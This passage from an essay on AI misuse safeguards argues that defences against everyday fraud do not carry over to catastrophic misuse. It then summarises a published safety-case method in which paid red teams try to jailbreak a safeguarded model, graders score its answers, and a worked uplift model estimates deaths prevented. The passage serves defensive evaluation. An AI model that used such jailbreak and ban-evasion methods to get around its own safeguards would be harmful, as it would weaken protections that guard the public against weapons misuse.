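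Investigating fraud also gives a team regular practice. Fraud investigators see new cases every day, and complaints from victims show them which rules failed. By the time a serious case arrives, they know how to preserve evidence and whom to call. Investigators who dealt only with plots to cause mass deaths might wait months for a real case, and would rarely find out whether they had missed one.

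Defences against everyday abuse don't carry over to catastrophic misuse if the company only patches the fault that made the news, as Microsoft did when it blocked prompts that CNBC had described, because a list of blocked words is little use to a team trying to prevent the misuse of pathogens.

A series of quick fixes may even make managers overconfident about how well the company handles misuse, because each scandal ends without a disaster. The Baker Panel similarly warned that at refineries, time without an accident can contribute to "a dangerous and growing sense of complacency". It also thought BP might have weakened process safety by overloading refinery staff with well-meant initiatives. A fraud team with thousands of open cases could likewise put off reviewing a single odd question about a toxin.

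The argument that defences against everyday abuse also help against catastrophic misuse is more convincing when a scandal leads a company to hire people and build systems than when it leads to a patch. xAI's hiring after the Grok scandal was at least the right kind of investment, but its value against more serious misuse depends on xAI also employing people who can recognise that misuse.

Even good account tools protect only the company that runs them. If a company bans an attacker for phishing, its competitors may never find out, since the developers' agreement to warn each other probably doesn't cover ordinary fraud. Bans also don't prevent misuse of open-weight models, which people can run without an account.

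### What direct evidence of protection requires

A company that wants to know whether it is protected against catastrophic misuse has to test for that directly. One way to organise the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues, who include the head of the British red team, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

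Experts on the threat first write a representative set of dangerous requests. Skilled attackers then try to get the safeguarded model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each attacker has obtained after a given time. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards). The developer pays the attackers well for success and doesn't hire anyone who owns shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer the safeguards to look strong.

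The developer tests bans separately, because constantly losing accounts would slow the attackers down and make the results erratic. In the main test, the developer tells attackers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer needs to run this second test only once for a given set of checks, so it could use the result for fraud, hacking and biology. It would have to repeat the main test for each danger, with new requests and new experts.

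The next step turns hours into risk. The expected yearly damage is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of serious attempts a year, *D* is the average damage if one succeeds, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after working for time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded model and again for a world without the model. The difference, called uplift, is the damage the model adds.

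Safeguards lower the uplift by slowing attackers down. For an attacker who makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days on an unprotected model and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days on a protected one, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. An attacker who persists reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some give up before then.

In an invented example, twenty people a year try to make a weapon. Eighteen give up after 90 days and two after 150. Each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without AI, which rises to 2% with 60 days of help from an unprotected model. Safeguards add another 60 days to the time needed to get the same help, and bans and identity checks account for 40 of those days.

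| Situation | Days needed | People who get that far | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | – | 0.020 | – |
| Unprotected model | 60 | 20 | 0.400 | 0.380 |
| All safeguards | 120 | 2 | 0.058 | 0.038 |
| Safeguards without bans and identity checks | 80 | 20 | 0.400 | 0.380 |

If each success would kill 1,000 people, the safeguards cut the expected deaths that the model adds from 380 a year to 38. Without bans and identity checks, which a fraud team might have built, the other safeguards would achieve nothing, because everyone would still finish within 90 days. But if the classifiers and refusal training added 35 days on their own, the bans would make no difference, because 18 people would give up anyway. So how much shared tools help against catastrophe depends on how patient attackers are and how strong the specific safeguards are, and a company can't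 learn either from its record on scams.

Testing before release isn't enough, because many more people attack a model once it is public. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after release, lets the team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the black market, and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. If it can't, it restricts access to the model. Clymer and colleagues tested the one-month deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because a novice needs a long time to finish a weapon.

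They acknowledge that their model is a toy model and that its numbers are highly uncertain. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much harm they would do, and nobody has good data on any of these. Cautious estimates make the developer less likely to underrate the danger, but overly cautious ones cause false alarms and burden the company needlessly. The example also covers only novices, so it wouldn't show that an AI model is safe from misuse by a well-funded group.

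The method works best for slow projects that need many answers, such as making a pathogen. It works less well for hacking, which can cause damage in many ways that experts may not all think of. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing harmful tasks that are unusually easy or look almost innocent, reasoning that attackers who fail at these will probably fail at the rest. They leave open how to handle attacks that take only a few requests or a few days, for which a month-long safeguard repair would be far too slow.
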